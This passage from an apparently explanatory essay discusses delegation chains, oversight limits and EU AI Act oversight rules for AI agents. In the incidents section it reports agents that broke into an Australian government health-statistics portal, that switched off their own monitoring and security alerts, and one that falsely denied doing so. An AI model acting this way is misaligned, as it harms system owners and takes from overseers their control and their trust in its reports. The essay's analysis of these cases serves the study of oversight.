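One of these is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about whether they are a good idea. Suppose the user asks the office agent to get three quotes for new printers without revealing the budget. The agent tells a second agent to write a description of what the company needs, and includes the budget as background. The second agent passes everything to a third, which contacts the suppliers and mentions the budget. Each agent did what it was told, but the restriction was lost. If a restriction had a 95% chance of surviving each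 handoff, it would have an 86% chance of surviving three handoffs and only a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to recognize when a request that breaks no rule is still ambiguous in context, and to challenge it or ask a person. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". They warn that agents may not do this, because language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. A steep authority gradient (a large difference in rank or experience) can similarly keep a junior pilot from speaking up.

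They also propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If not, the agent should split the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked. This works well for software, where a test can check each component, but less well for an apology to a customer, where every sentence can be accurate and polite while the letter as a whole makes things worse.

Long chains also make supervision harder. Managers can supervise only so many people, a limit known as the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, but they give no number. That number will depend on the task and on how much the company is willing to pay for accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that when subagents work in parallel on parts of a task, the user no longer sees a single thread of actions.

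AI agents can also delegate to people. The office agent can't pay an invoice, but it could ask the company's bookkeeper to pay it. The bookkeeper might assume the user had approved the payment, and the user might assume the bookkeeper would check it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes diffuse in this way unless roles are strict and each agent has a limited scope. They also want "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions.

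They propose this framework but report no experiment that tests it. It would also add work, since agents would have to negotiate terms, monitor one another and verify results. They accept that short, predictable tasks of little importance should skip these steps. A simpler safeguard would be to prevent any agent from passing on more authority than it has. Software would attach each restriction to the task instead of relying on each agent to pass it on. The third agent in the printer example would then have had no access to the budget.

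### Agents that exceeded their authority

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

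OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information or patient records, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the unauthorized access and for how it responded.

Nobody had told the agent to break in, but an instruction to research medical spending doesn't specify which methods are acceptable. A human researcher who was refused the data would normally stop trying to get it. The case also shows that withholding passwords isn't enough, since the agent didn't need one. Limits on which websites it could contact would have been a stronger barrier.

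People learned of the breach too late to stop it. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day, 12 weeks after the breach. That delay left them further out of the loop than any operator in the simulator studies. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

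ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's account of two incidents in October. In the first, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second, an agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not.

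Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed weakening them. OpenAI says the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Each agent took a narrow instruction to cover something its author had not had in mind. Sheridan and Hennessy's "blanket authorization" works only if the supervisor and the machine agree on what it covers.

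The false denial raises a different problem. If a machine that is supposed to report every action (level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) gives a false report, it is operating at level 9 or worse without the human knowing. The record of an agent's actions should therefore come from a system the agent can't edit. Like moving money, changing its own permissions or monitoring should be on the list of things an agent may never do.

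These cases show that agents can exceed their authority, but not how often they do. All three come from one company, which searched for such behaviour and published what it found. Companies that publish nothing may have had fewer incidents or looked less carefully.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas where a system can count as high-risk, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but one that files receipts normally would not.

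Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

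These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027 and notes that the oversight obligations have not changed. The deadline is August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

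So no court has had to decide whether a person who approves almost everything meets the requirement. Article 14 sets no minimum number of refusals, and a high approval rate reveals little about whether the overseer catches bad recommendations. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad and the overseer approves 97% of the total, the 30 refusals could include all 20 bad ones or none of them.

A company could defend such an overseer by pointing out that Article 14 is mainly about design. The company's system has a clear display and a stop button, and its staff have the training and the right to refuse. On this reading, someone who rarely refuses is still overseeing the system, just as a lifeguard who rarely enters the water is still on duty.

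The Act requires *effective* oversight by competent people, and an overseer who misses most bad recommendations does not provide it, even with a good stop button. A company could test its overseers by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation whose effects it has blocked, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and recording how many they catch. If they caught only one in seven, it would be hard to call the oversight effective.

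Warning overseers about automation bias will probably not be enough, because they also need fewer cases and more time for each. Safin and Balta add that public bodies have built their oversight around occasional approvals, which poorly suits agents that work continuously and across departments. A checkpoint at least gives auditors a record of where a person could have refused, though not of whether that person understood the question.

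The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face matching. With some exceptions, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps if their errors are independent, since two people who each miss 30% of false matches will both miss only 9%. It adds little if both trust the computer for the same reason.

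### The dispute over final authority

In November 2026, the leaders of three AI companies argued over a larger version of the same question. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse an AI control once it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

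Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Axios report's description of his views, but Axios stood by it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination to a machine or an autocrat. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control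 and agency" without changing what they build.

The three leaders' stated positions on governing society are close. The harder disagreement is about individual life-and-death decisions. Amodei said in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he also expects many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Research on older automation gives some support to the argument from results. A rule that a human must always have the last word would do harm in cases like Inagaki's take-off decision, sometimes including deaths.

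Better performance doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but the patient can still refuse it. The case for handing over driving is stronger because a bad driver also endangers other people. The case for handing over a decision is therefore strongest when a person's mistakes would harm others who have not agreed to the risk, and weakest when people are deciding how to live.

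The evidence is also better for cars than for economies, which nobody can run a million times. Engineers can count crashes over millions of similar journeys, and almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but people disagree about what a good economy would look like. This is Sheridan's old objection that the criteria for a good decision may be impossible to elicit, and a more capable machine does not remove it. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described, only as a possibility, a future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. That looks more like governing than completing a task.

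The distinction between the two may also be hard to maintain. Choosing whom to interview, whom to lend to and which patient to treat first are separate tasks, and an agent could handle each one entirely. If agents did all of them everywhere, they would decide much of what governments and employers decide now, without anyone having voted for it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep the legal power to overrule agents but understand too little to know when to use it.

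How much authority to give agents also depends on what workers want. Yijia Shao and colleagues, in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), surveyed US workers and AI experts and found that workers often want more human control over their tasks than the experts think necessary. Both groups can be right, because an expert can judge how much human help an agent needs to finish a task, but a worker may also care about doing the work, understanding it or having to answer for it. Zuboff's bill collectors lost some control over their work when the computer began assigning their accounts, even if the bills still got paid.

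A practical test for handing a decision to an agent is whether people could take it back. A company that lets an agent approve refunds for a month can easily stop. If it keeps the arrangement for ten years and dismisses everyone who knew how to judge a refund, it still has the right to stop but may no longer be able to. Anyone who wants humans to keep final authority over an agent has to pay for people who can do the work themselves, even in years when they aren't needed.
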